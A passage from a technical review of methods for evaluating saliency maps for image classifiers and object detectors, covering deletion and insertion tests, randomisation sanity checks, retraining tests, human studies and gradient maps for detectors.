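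$$0.25\left(\frac{0.9+0.5}{2}+\frac{0.5+0.2}{2}+\frac{0.2+0.1}{2}+\frac{0.1+0}{2}\right) = 0.3125$$

Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most salient pixels first, so a large area under the curve is good. *ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025), a framework for evaluating explanations of detectors, also subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

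Both tests use only the order of the pixels by saliency, so two maps that look quite different get the same result if they rank the pixels identically. A related measure, μFidelity, uses the saliency values themselves. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) defines it as the correlation between the total saliency of random sets of pixels and the fall in the model's score when each set is hidden.

Sometimes no ranking of an image's parts gives the highest-scoring set of every size. For example, the "bicycle" score might be 0.4 with only the saddle visible, 0.3 with one wheel, 0.6 with the saddle and a wheel, and 0.9 with both wheels. The best single part is the saddle, but the best pair is the two wheels, so a ranking that starts with the saddle cannot have the best pair as its first two parts. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that the ranking with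 the largest insertion area gives the best set of every size, provided that the best set of each size contains the next smaller best set.

They also train a second network to produce maps with a large insertion area, which shows how far a method can be fitted to the test. A good insertion score is then no longer independent evidence, so they add other checks, including stability and weight randomisation. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that neither test measures whether a map separates a class from a similar one. A map that marks a whole dog can score well on "husky" without showing why the classifier did not choose "wolf".

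### Finding the detection again

After every edit, the tester can read the probability of the same class from a classifier. A detector returns new boxes each time, so the tester needs a rule for recognising the original detection among them.

Padmanabhan and colleagues used two scoring rules. Fixed-slot scoring, which they call the single-box setting, uses the output slot that held the original detection, whatever it now contains. Matched-detection scoring, their "realistic" setting, searches the final detections for one with the same class and an IoU above 0.9 with the original box. If there is none, the class probability counts as zero.

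This choice can affect the result more than the map does. Suppose the values in the worked example came from the left-hand person's slot, and the box's IoU with the original fell to 0.85 after the first edit and never recovered. For a box 100 pixels wide, an IoU of 0.85 corresponds to a sideways shift of about 8 pixels.

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
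| Fixed slot | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| Matched detection, IoU above 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1125 |

A lower score is better, so the second rule makes the same map look almost three times as good, although the evidence for "person" faded exactly as before. In an insertion test, the zeros make the map look worse instead. A confidence cut-off can also distort the score. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) accepted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.7. Under that rule, the 0.5 after the first edit would count as zero, and the score would be 0.1125 even if the box had not moved.

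Tracking a fixed slot's score can be misleading because a neighbouring slot may start detecting the person instead. The original slot's score then drops sharply while the final output hardly changes. In Faster R-CNN, the second stage scores a new list of proposals for every edited photo, so the same position in the list may hold a different region.

Matching by class alone is too loose. Andres and colleagues illustrate this with a photo of two people beside a robot arm. Even with one person largely covered, the "person" score stayed high because the detector still found the other. Their remedy, D-Deletion, records at each step the value

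$$\max_j \; O_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[C_j = C_t] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{IoU}(L_j, L_t) > \gamma]$$

where $O_j$, $C_j$ and $L_j$ are the confidence, class and box of new detection $j$, and $C_t$ and $L_t$ are the original class and box. The threshold $\gamma$ still needs care. The two people in the street photo have boxes with an IoU of one third, so a threshold of 0.3 would accept the right-hand person as a match for the left-hand one.

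A graded score avoids the sudden drop to zero. For detectors, Petsiuk and colleagues recorded the highest similarity, in box and class together, between the original detection and any new candidate. If the box shifts to an IoU of 0.85, the score falls only slightly. But their method, D-RISE, builds its maps from the same similarity score, which gives it an advantage in the test.

The tester must also choose which quantity to follow. Padmanabhan and colleagues tracked seven, including the class probability, the IoU and the movement of the box in pixels. They measured each one under both deletion and insertion, with both matching rules, which gave 28 scores. Movement has no natural value when the detection is missing, so they entered a large number.

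### Unusual images and the choice of fill

Deletion and insertion have the same problem as masking methods, since the score may change because the edited photo looks unnatural. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko noticed that a classifier can mistake an oval patch of a photo on a plain canvas for a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred photo. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

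The fill can determine which method scores best, even for a linear model. Suppose pixel A has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and pixel B has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 2. Setting A to zero lowers the score by 0.9, while setting B to zero lowers it by only 0.2, so A matters more. But adding the same amount of noise to each pixel changes the score twice as much for B, so B matters more. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that for linear models, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion are among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the fill is zero. When the fill is uniform noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad are among the best instead.

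They then scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photos with 11 different fills, and the deletion ranking changed greatly from fill to fill. The insertion ranking was steadier, but because of a flaw in the score. About 80% of it came from images far from the training data, as measured in the network's own features, so maps scored well on insertion mostly by quickly making a strange image look normal to the network. Most of the deletion score came from the early, lightly edited images, as in the worked example, where 84% of the area lies in the first half of the removals.

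Filling the deleted regions with realistic content can hide the evidence that a model relies on them. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test deletes the snow, an image generator paints in more snow, and the classifier's score stays high. The same would happen with a detector that relies on context.

As an alternative, they optimise a fill image for the network under test until the activations entering the network's last layer are close to zero, so that the image contains almost no class information for that network. This fill removed more information than the usual fills while staying closer to the training data. However, each network needs its own fill image, and the optimiser may not find the best one.

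Transformers allow a cleaner kind of removal called attention masking, in which the model leaves the chosen patches out of its attention calculations. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared it with three fills on a breast MRI classifier. With black patches, a random ranking had a deletion score of 0.355 and the six methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so they were barely distinguishable from chance. With attention masking, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the best two methods scored 0.336. The team also stresses that the ranking of the methods depended on the fill, but this evidence is weak for the top two, whose confidence intervals overlapped each other under every fill.

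Both teams worked with classifiers. In DETR, a convolutional network processes the photo before the transformer masks a patch, so neighbouring positions already contain some information from that patch.

### Retraining after removal

In RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), the tester computes a map for every training image, removes the most salient pixels and trains a new network on the edited images, so that the network is tested on the kind of images it was trained on. If the maps found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than the original.

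*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) left ROAR out of its experiments because it requires a lot of computation and can only judge a method as a whole, not an individual map. ROAR also tests a different network from the one the map explained. If the original classifier recognised bicycles by the front wheel and the map correctly highlighted it, a new network could learn to use the rear wheel instead. Accuracy would then hardly fall, so a faithful method would score poorly. Poolpol and colleagues add that filling the removed pixels with a fixed value can distort the results, a problem that led other researchers to develop ROAD, a variant with more natural fills.

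### Do the tests agree?

Tomsett and colleagues examined the tests themselves. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photos in ten classes, and scored four saliency methods on the dataset's 10,000 test images. They also scored an edge detector as a control, because it ignores the network.

Two of their tests measured the average fall in confidence over up to 100 removals, one starting with the most salient pixels and the other with the least salient. A third changed one pixel at a time and calculated the correlation between each pixel's saliency and the resulting fall in confidence. The team ran each test both ways, replacing pixels either with the dataset's average colour or with random colours.

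When the most salient pixels were replaced first, the gradient multiplied by the pixel value scored best with the average colour as the replacement, and a version of SHAP scored best with random colours. When the least salient pixels were replaced first, the ranking reversed and the edge detector scored best. An edge detector gives low values to flat areas such as sky, and replacing those with an average colour removes little information.

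Agreement between images was also poor. The team used Krippendorff's α, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The measure of agreement equals 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. Scores from different tests were also only weakly related. Scores from the one-pixel test had a correlation of between 0 and 0.34 with scores from removing the most salient pixels first, and a slightly negative correlation with scores from removing the least salient first.

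The team tested only one small network and presents the results as an illustration of what can go wrong. The averages over 10,000 images were precise, so a test can reliably separate two methods on average and still be a poor guide to the map for an individual photo. However precise the averages are, a different fill can change which method has the best one.

Researchers have tried to fix this by combining scores. One such score, SRG, was meant to make rankings consistent across fills, but Picard and colleagues found that the rankings were still not fully consistent when they added more methods and fills. *SVD-Fusion CAM* instead reports pointing scores alongside deletion and insertion scores and treats them as complementary. Tomsett and colleagues also recommend using several tests. The maps tested should include a random ranking and an edge detector, because a test that ranks either highly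 is not measuring faithfulness.

### Randomised weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues introduced two randomisation tests in 2018. In the first, the tester progressively replaces the trained weights in the network's layers with random ones, making new maps along the way. In the second, the tester trains a network on randomly labelled photos, so it cannot learn anything real about the classes. Picard and colleagues explain that if the maps still look the same, they depend only on the image.

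This is only a minimum requirement, because a map that changes from one meaningless pattern to another can pass the test too. The result also depends on how the tester compares the maps, because judging them by eye can miss differences that a pixel-by-pixel correlation would find.

A detector with random weights may return no detections, so the tester has to track a fixed slot in the detector's output. Padmanabhan and colleagues did this and found that the maps for a chain changed a great deal from an untrained detector to a fully trained one, while those for a small hook changed much less. A test on a single class could therefore be misleading.

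### Images with a known answer

Some tests add a marker to the training data so that testers know what a correct map should highlight. Petsiuk and colleagues put a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box in COCO and a yellow dot at the top right corner of every stop sign's, then trained the detector YOLOv3 on the marked photos. On unmarked photos, its accuracy for the two classes fell by 11% and 13%, which suggests that it relied on the dots. The team then moved a dot elsewhere. If the detector reported a hydrant there, a correct map would highlight the dot.

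Training shows that the detector uses the dots in general, but not how much it relied on the dot in a particular photo. A map that doesn't highlight the dot could be correct if the detector recognised the stop sign by its shape. The test is most convincing for errors that appear when the dot is added and disappear when it is removed.

Grid tests join several photos, say four in a square, and compute a saliency map for the class of one of them. The result is the share of saliency in that photo's cell, so a uniform map gets 25% on a four-photo grid. Context is again the weak point, because the classifier processes the whole grid and the other cells may have affected its score for that class.

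Computer-generated images give testers more control. FunnyBirds contains artificial birds with removable parts, such as a beak or a tail, so a tester can remove one part and measure how much it mattered without leaving a grey hole in the image. *ConEx* (2026) used 500 of these images to check whether maps covered all the important parts and no others, and whether they distinguished between classes. Such results may not carry over to real photos. Tomsett and colleagues also tried rule-generated images, but they could obtain known answers only for very simple models, and the results did not match those from more complex models and data.

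### Stability

A stability test makes small changes to the photo that leave the output almost the same, and measures how much the map $M$ changes. A common version averages over $n$ samples of faint noise $\epsilon_k$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert M(x+\epsilon_k) - M(x)\rVert}{\lVert M(x)\rVert}$$

Random noise is a mild test. Poolpol and colleagues cite work in which researchers designed image changes that were too small to see but substantially altered the maps. Methods that use random masks also need to be run twice on the same photo to check whether the maps match.

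A stable map can be useless, since a map that is the same for every photo is perfectly stable. A map can also change and still be accurate, because the model may have switched from one piece of evidence to another while its score stayed the same. With detectors, the tester has to confirm that the two maps being compared explain the same detection, or a change of box will look like a fault in the method.

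### Tests with people

Gaze studies record where people look while they search for or recognise an object, then calculate how closely the saliency map matches. Like the pointing game, this measures plausibility, but in more detail, because people tend to look at particular parts of an object. It also shares the pointing game's weakness that an accurate map can score badly. If a model recognises cows by the grass, its map should highlight the grass and so should not match human gaze. Where people look also depends on what the experimenter asks them to do.

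In other studies, people judge the maps. Padmanabhan and colleagues showed 52 people pairs of maps for the same detection and asked which was better. They turned the answers into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The ratings are relative, so one method will come first even if all of them are poor.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested whether people prefer the saliency maps of a stronger detector. They picked 242 objects that a strong and a weak version of YOLOv3 had both detected correctly, and showed 32 people a map from each. Participants preferred the stronger detector's map in 50.2% of judgements and the weaker detector's in 27.4%. This suggests that the maps contain some information about which detector is better. But participants judged only which map looked more sensible, so they could prefer the weaker detector's map when the stronger one makes good use of context.

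Asking people to predict the model's behaviour avoids this problem. An experimenter could show people the map for the left-hand person, ask them whether the detector will still find that person once the bicycle is covered, and then run the detector to see who was right. The experiment also needs a second group that sees the photo and the box but no map, because people can often guess the answer without one.

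## How reliable are saliency maps for classifiers?

Most evidence on reliability comes from classifiers, and much of it goes back to the two randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018).

For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues mainly used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and randomised its weights in 17 steps from the output to the input. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). For the label test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks fitted more than 95% of the training images, although they did no better than chance on new images.

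Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. For one network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map looked virtually the same after the team randomised every weight.

Adebayo and colleagues later corrected part of this result, their report that Guided Backpropagation did not respond to the weights at all. Its maps do become distorted when the lower layers are randomized, but they still don't respond to the higher layers. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports that the maps stay identical when only the last layer changes. That layer produces the class scores, so maps that don't depend on it cannot explain why the street photo scored high for "person" and not for "bicycle".

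In Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had lost their trained weights, because the method multiplies by the image's pixel values, which contain the outline. But the signs in the map became scrambled almost at once, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero for signed values while staying high for absolute values.

Grad-CAM passed, but that result also depended on how similarity was measured. By structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

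### What repeats of the test found in 2026

*FedXCrop* (2026) ran the weight test on a crop disease classifier, using 40 images of apple plants. The table gives the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation, so a value near zero means the original map depended on the trained weights.

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier layer only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
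| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the four blocks below it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad's maps hardly changed after the loss of the classifier layer, and *FedXCrop* counts this as a partial failure. SmoothGrad's higher score than Grad-CAM at hitting diseased spots in the pointing game may therefore partly reflect the structure of the image.

In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a transformer for medical images, whether RISE passed the randomisation test depended on how similarity was measured. After randomisation, RISE maps had a cosine similarity of almost 1 with the originals, which looks like a clear failure, but the ranking of the patches and the set of top patches had changed.

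The nonzero background of RISE maps is enough to cause this disagreement. Take two maps of 100 patches, each with ten patches at 1 and the rest at 0.75, and let the bright patches be in completely different places. The cosine similarity is still

$$\frac{20 \times 0.75 + 80 \times 0.75^2}{10 \times 1 + 90 \times 0.75^2} = \frac{60}{60.6} \approx 0.99$$

LIME and KernelSHAP have a similar problem. Their segments come from the photo alone, so the segment outlines appear in the map whatever the network has learned. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tested both methods on 565 ImageNet photos. On two of the networks, the edge patterns in their maps kept a correlation of about 0.86 with the originals, although the pixel rankings had little in common.

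### Can a good method fail the test?

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail a sanity check. An MNIST image, for example, contains one digit on an empty background. An untrained network responds to the digit's strokes, and a trained network needs them to recognise the digit. A good method would therefore highlight the digit for both networks, producing similar maps.

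They therefore built tasks in which trained and untrained networks should give different maps. In one, they joined two small photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups of classes. Its accuracy was about 77%. Maps from an untrained network covered both photos, but for the trained network, both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients gave maps that covered only the espresso.

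This shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training, but it doesn't remove the objection about the last layer. Training on these pairs can change the lower layers, and the method does respond to those. Yona and Greenfeld also tested only two methods and judged the maps by eye.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a flaw in the scoring. One factor in the structural similarity of two maps $A$ and $B$ is

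$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If a method returns pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. The method then gets an excellent result without explaining anything. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which gives them an advantage in this test.

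Randomising from the output downwards also leaves much of the network working. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strongly active features also usually stay influential. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that if one group of features is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group outweighs the stronger one under random weights with a probability of at most about 3%.

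Skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When the team randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the LRP maps barely changed. The class scores still correlated with the originals, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

The team also compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photos by replacing the top-ranked regions with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the weight test. Blurring mostly removes edges and texture, so this comparison may favour maps that highlight edges. Still, the two rankings cannot both be right. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the weights, but recommend using the weight test only as a pass-or-fail check.

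### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix the scoring in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Their first version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the photo before comparing it, so that noise no longer lowers the similarity. Gradient methods then did worse, and the largest gap between methods on VGG-16 shrank from 0.38 to 0.34.

Their other version doesn't compare maps with each other at all. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

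$$\frac{H(\hat{M}) - H(M)}{H(M)}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the binned saliency values, $M$ is the original map and $\hat{M}$ is the map of the random network. A map of pure noise has the same entropy before and after the network is randomized, so it should score about zero.

The team ran this test on ten methods and a random map, using networks trained on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Guided Backpropagation now ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad. No method ranked best in every setting, and in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of LRP ranked below the random map, though by small margins. The team also rated how consistently each version of the test behaved under small and large disturbances, and the ratings ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

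The maps from all ten methods changed at least somewhat when the network was randomized, so all ten pass the test on its loosest reading. But a map can depend on the weights without depending on the class, so *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) adds a check that compares the map for the chosen class with the map for another class.

### Removing the pixels that a map ranks highest

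The best insertion scores now come from methods that search for them. One greedy search divides a photo into 64 regions and repeatedly adds the region that raises the class score most. Each map takes about 4,000 runs of the classifier. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves this search by first looking for a good small set of regions to start from.

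On ResNet-101, the insertion score for correctly classified photos rose from 0.841 to 0.848, but the deletion score got slightly worse, rising from 0.130 to 0.142. Both searches maximise nearly the same quantity the insertion test measures, so their large lead over gradient methods is not independent evidence.

Retraining avoids the problem of unnatural images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced a retraining test called ROAR in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and applied it to ImageNet and to datasets of birds and food. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels and trained five ResNet-50 networks for each ranking and each fraction of pixels removed.

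Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5% when the network was not retrained. A network trained on images altered this way reached 63.5%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the altered images being unlike the training images, rather than from lost information.

Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, although it takes 15 times the computation in this setup. Two variants of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean.

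Hooker and colleagues didn't include Grad-CAM, but later studies did, using the small photos of CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), when Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation chose which pixels to remove, retrained networks kept their full accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM was among the best methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reported the same contrast between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients.

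Part of Grad-CAM's lead may come from its blurriness. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps without using the model or the data. This cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They traced the effect to blurry maps, which also did better under ROAD. Similarly, in the 2021 study, smoothing the maps of the study's own method raised their score to about Grad-CAM's level. A network can probably guess an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing patch.

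Reliability also depends on the task. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heatmaps on classifiers that recognise AI-generated images. It limits this conclusion to that task because other researchers found that several methods beat a random baseline on photos centred on an object. Evidence of AI generation may be spread over the whole image, leaving few distinct regions for a heatmap to highlight.

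### Comparisons across methods, models and scores

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) uses grids of photos and fixes the problem that other cells can affect a class score. In one setting, the network processes each cell separately, so a class score can depend only on its own cell and any saliency elsewhere is certainly wrong. Plain gradients are zero in the disconnected cells, but Grad-CAM can mark them because it gives a channel the same weight everywhere on the grid.

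They also pointed out that comparisons usually run Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and Integrated Gradients at the pixels. When they ran both at the last layer, much of Grad-CAM's advantage in localisation disappeared. Some of the reported differences between methods therefore come from the choice of layer.

In *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods on artificial birds they had built. Their follow-up, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), used a single-deletion test on real photos. They first trained the classifier on photos with missing patches so that it would not find them unusual. They then deleted one patch at a time and checked whether the fall in the score matched the patch's saliency. Unlike ROAR, this tests the same network that the map explains.

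In a comparison of 23 methods, networks designed to be explainable did better than standard ones, and signed saliency values did better than earlier work had suggested. The result for signed values fits the weight tests, where taking absolute values hid most of the change in Integrated Gradients. The quality of the maps also depended on the network's design, so a ranking of methods on one network may not hold for another. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that larger networks don't always produce better maps.

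The broadest comparison is LATEC, which Klein, Lüth and colleagues describe in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). It covers 17 methods and 20 scores in 7,560 combinations, on 3D scans and point clouds as well as photos. Scores meant to measure the same property often disagreed, so a researcher who picks only a few can get almost any ranking. Expected Gradients, the version of Integrated Gradients with several baselines, ranked best overall, though most earlier comparisons had left it out.

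A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. *SAM* (2020) examined Meaningful Perturbation, which optimises a mask over many steps. On ordinary classifiers, maps after 10, 150 or 450 steps differed greatly from those after the default 300. The maps were more stable on classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes to the image.

The studies agree more about which methods are weak than about which are strong. Guided Backpropagation does poorly whenever the test depends on the class or on retraining, and Integrated Gradients with a single black baseline does poorly under ROAR. The ranking of the better methods depends on the layer, the fill and the score.

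### Do the maps help people?

Radiologists can outline where a disease is visible, which gives medical studies a demanding standard for judging saliency maps. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, compared seven methods on ten conditions. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the radiologists' outlines. All seven methods matched the outlines significantly less well than a separate group of radiologists did, and Grad-CAM fell furthest behind that group on small or irregular shapes.

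These are plausibility scores, so a faithful map can score poorly, for instance if the classifier recognises a collapsed lung by the tube used to treat it. But a doctor who reads a poorly scoring map as the location of the disease would be misled whether or not the map is faithful.

*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) added checks that don't assume the classifier looks where doctors do. The checks involved randomising the weights and comparing maps between two trained copies of the same network and between different networks. All eight methods failed at least one of the paper's criteria. Some evidence for transformers is more encouraging. *xAI-CV* cites a study of collapsed lungs in which attention-based maps matched the abnormal regions better than Grad-CAM's did, and doctors rated them higher.

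Other experiments measured whether saliency maps help people understand a classifier. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) had 1,150 participants learn to predict a classifier's answers. Maps helped when the classifier used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves, but no method helped people predict a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, which is enough for the husky task. To predict a mistake, people also need to know how the classifier interpreted that evidence, which a heatmap doesn't show.

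In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Giang Nguyen, Kim and Anh Nguyen (2021) asked people to judge whether a classifier was right. Saliency maps helped them no more than similar training photos did. When telling dog breeds apart, people with maps did worse than the classifier alone. The methods' scores on automatic tests also poorly predicted how much they helped people.

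Errors that nobody suspects are even harder to find. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on cues that the team had added to the images. The maps mostly failed to reveal this reliance to someone who didn't know the cue, especially when the cue was a blurred background. A blur has no outline, so a map that highlights the background looks like any other map that spreads beyond the object. Some maps also made classifiers appear to rely on the cue when they didn't.

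The watermark in the PASCAL VOC photos was an easier case because it was visible and confined to a small area, and the researchers compared many maps instead of judging one.

### A mathematical limit

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of these failures are unavoidable for a large family of methods, those with both completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Linearity means that the map of a sum of two models is the sum of their maps.

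One input is enough to see the problem. Suppose the score is 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$ and 1 at the actual input $x = 2$. Completeness forces the contribution to be 1. Yet the score could behave in any of these ways near $x = 2$:

| Score between 0 and 2 | Contribution | Slope just below 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rises to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays there | 1 | 0 |
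| Rises to 2 at $x = 1$, then falls to 1 | 1 | −1 |

Someone who sees only the contribution cannot tell whether a small increase in the input would raise the score, lower it or do nothing. Linearity allows Bilodeau and colleagues to extend the argument to many inputs. For a rich enough class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks, any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two such behaviours satisfies, in the worst case,

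$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

Sensitivity is how often the rule detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how often the rule rules it out when it is absent. Flipping a coin also gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1. The limit applies to common uses of attribution, including searching for spurious cues.

The theorem shows that the map is useless for such a question for some networks, but not that most trained networks are like this. It also doesn't cover methods without completeness, such as plain gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion. A plain gradient would distinguish the three cases in the table, although it doesn't measure the effect of larger changes.

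Bilodeau and colleagues show that once the user has defined the question precisely, running the model repeatedly can answer it better than many attribution methods. In the example, running the model at $x = 1.9$ and $x = 2.1$ would settle the question. To find out whether the classifier needs the bicycle to recognise a person, the user can cover the bicycle in several ways and look at the score.

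### Which methods have the strongest support?

Grad-CAM has the broadest support for finding the rough region that a convolutional classifier used. Its maps depend on the trained weights in most tests, and it did well in the retraining studies that included it and came closest to the radiologists. The maps are too coarse to outline a small object, and they can mark areas that had no influence on the prediction. Grad-CAM is good for a first look, but it doesn't prove that the classifier ignored everything outside the marked region.

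Masking is better evidence for a claim about a particular region because it directly measures a change in the output. Occlusion is enough when the user already has a region in mind. RISE and greedy search can suggest regions if there is time for thousands of runs, but the user should confirm the result with a different fill from the one that produced the map.

Expected Gradients has the best record where pixel-level detail matters, though most of the evidence comes from LATEC. Expected Gradients maps should keep their signs. Like other complete and linear methods, Expected Gradients is subject to the impossibility theorem, so it is suited to questions about how the score differs from the baselines, not about what a small change to the photo would do.

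Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM are unsuitable for explaining why a classifier chose one class over another, even when their maps look sharp. No method yet has good enough evidence behind it to certify that a classifier does not rely on unknown spurious cues.

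## How are gradient, activation and attention methods carried over to detectors?

A gradient method needs a single number to differentiate, so with a detector the user picks a detection and takes the gradient of one of its outputs. Pixel-level methods then run almost unchanged. Activation methods such as Grad-CAM need more changes, because their averaging removes the information that distinguishes one person in the image from another.

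### The gradient of one output

DExT, the toolkit by Padmanabhan and colleagues that makes one map for the class score and one for each box edge, takes this route. For an edge, the chain rule has to combine the gradients of two network outputs. In the notation used above for Faster R-CNN, the effect of a pixel value $p$ on the left and right edges is

$$\frac{\partial x_{\min}}{\partial p} = w_a\frac{\partial t_x}{\partial p} - \frac{w}{2}\,\frac{\partial t_w}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{\partial x_{\max}}{\partial p} = w_a\frac{\partial t_x}{\partial p} + \frac{w}{2}\,\frac{\partial t_w}{\partial p}$$

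Suppose the anchor and the box are both 100 pixels wide, and brightening one pixel by a unit raises $t_x$ by 0.01 and $t_w$ by 0.02. The box's center moves 1 pixel to the right and the box becomes 2 pixels wider, so its right edge moves 2 pixels and its left edge doesn't move. A map of the left edge would correctly leave this pixel blank, but a map of $t_x$ would mark it.

DExT can compute the maps with Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients or a SmoothGrad version of either. Guided Backpropagation is a doubtful choice here because DExT's five maps differ only in the output they start from, and on classifiers the method hardly responds to the last layers.

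Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the toolkit on Faster R-CNN and two one-stage detectors, SSD and EfficientDet-D0. In some photos, EfficientDet's maps for a box edge highlighted the matching side of the object. Faster R-CNN's maps had a sharp checkerboard pattern. When the team changed only SSD's backbone (the layers that compute the image features), the map for a wall changed from thin horizontal lines to one thick band. Different backbones may well use different evidence. But a checkerboard is unlikely to reflect evidence in a photo, so some of what these maps show comes from the architecture.

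The maps can also help explain errors. For example, EfficientDet labelled one dog as a cat, and the user can take the gradient of either the "cat" or the "dog" score for that box. The map highlighted a striped pattern along the edge of the dog's body, and Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that the detector treated the pattern as a long tail. This hypothesis is plausible, and covering the stripes and rerunning the detector would test it.

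*ODSmoothGrad* (Gwon and Howell, 2023) makes the same five maps with SmoothGrad, for Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detector RetinaNet. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the photo, but the noise moves the boxes. *ODSmoothGrad* uses 20 copies and treats two boxes from different copies as the same detection if their IoU exceeds 0.7. This rule would keep the two people in the street photo separate, because their boxes have an IoU of one third. If a detection disappears in a copy, that copy has no gradient for it, so the average includes only the copies in which the detection remains.

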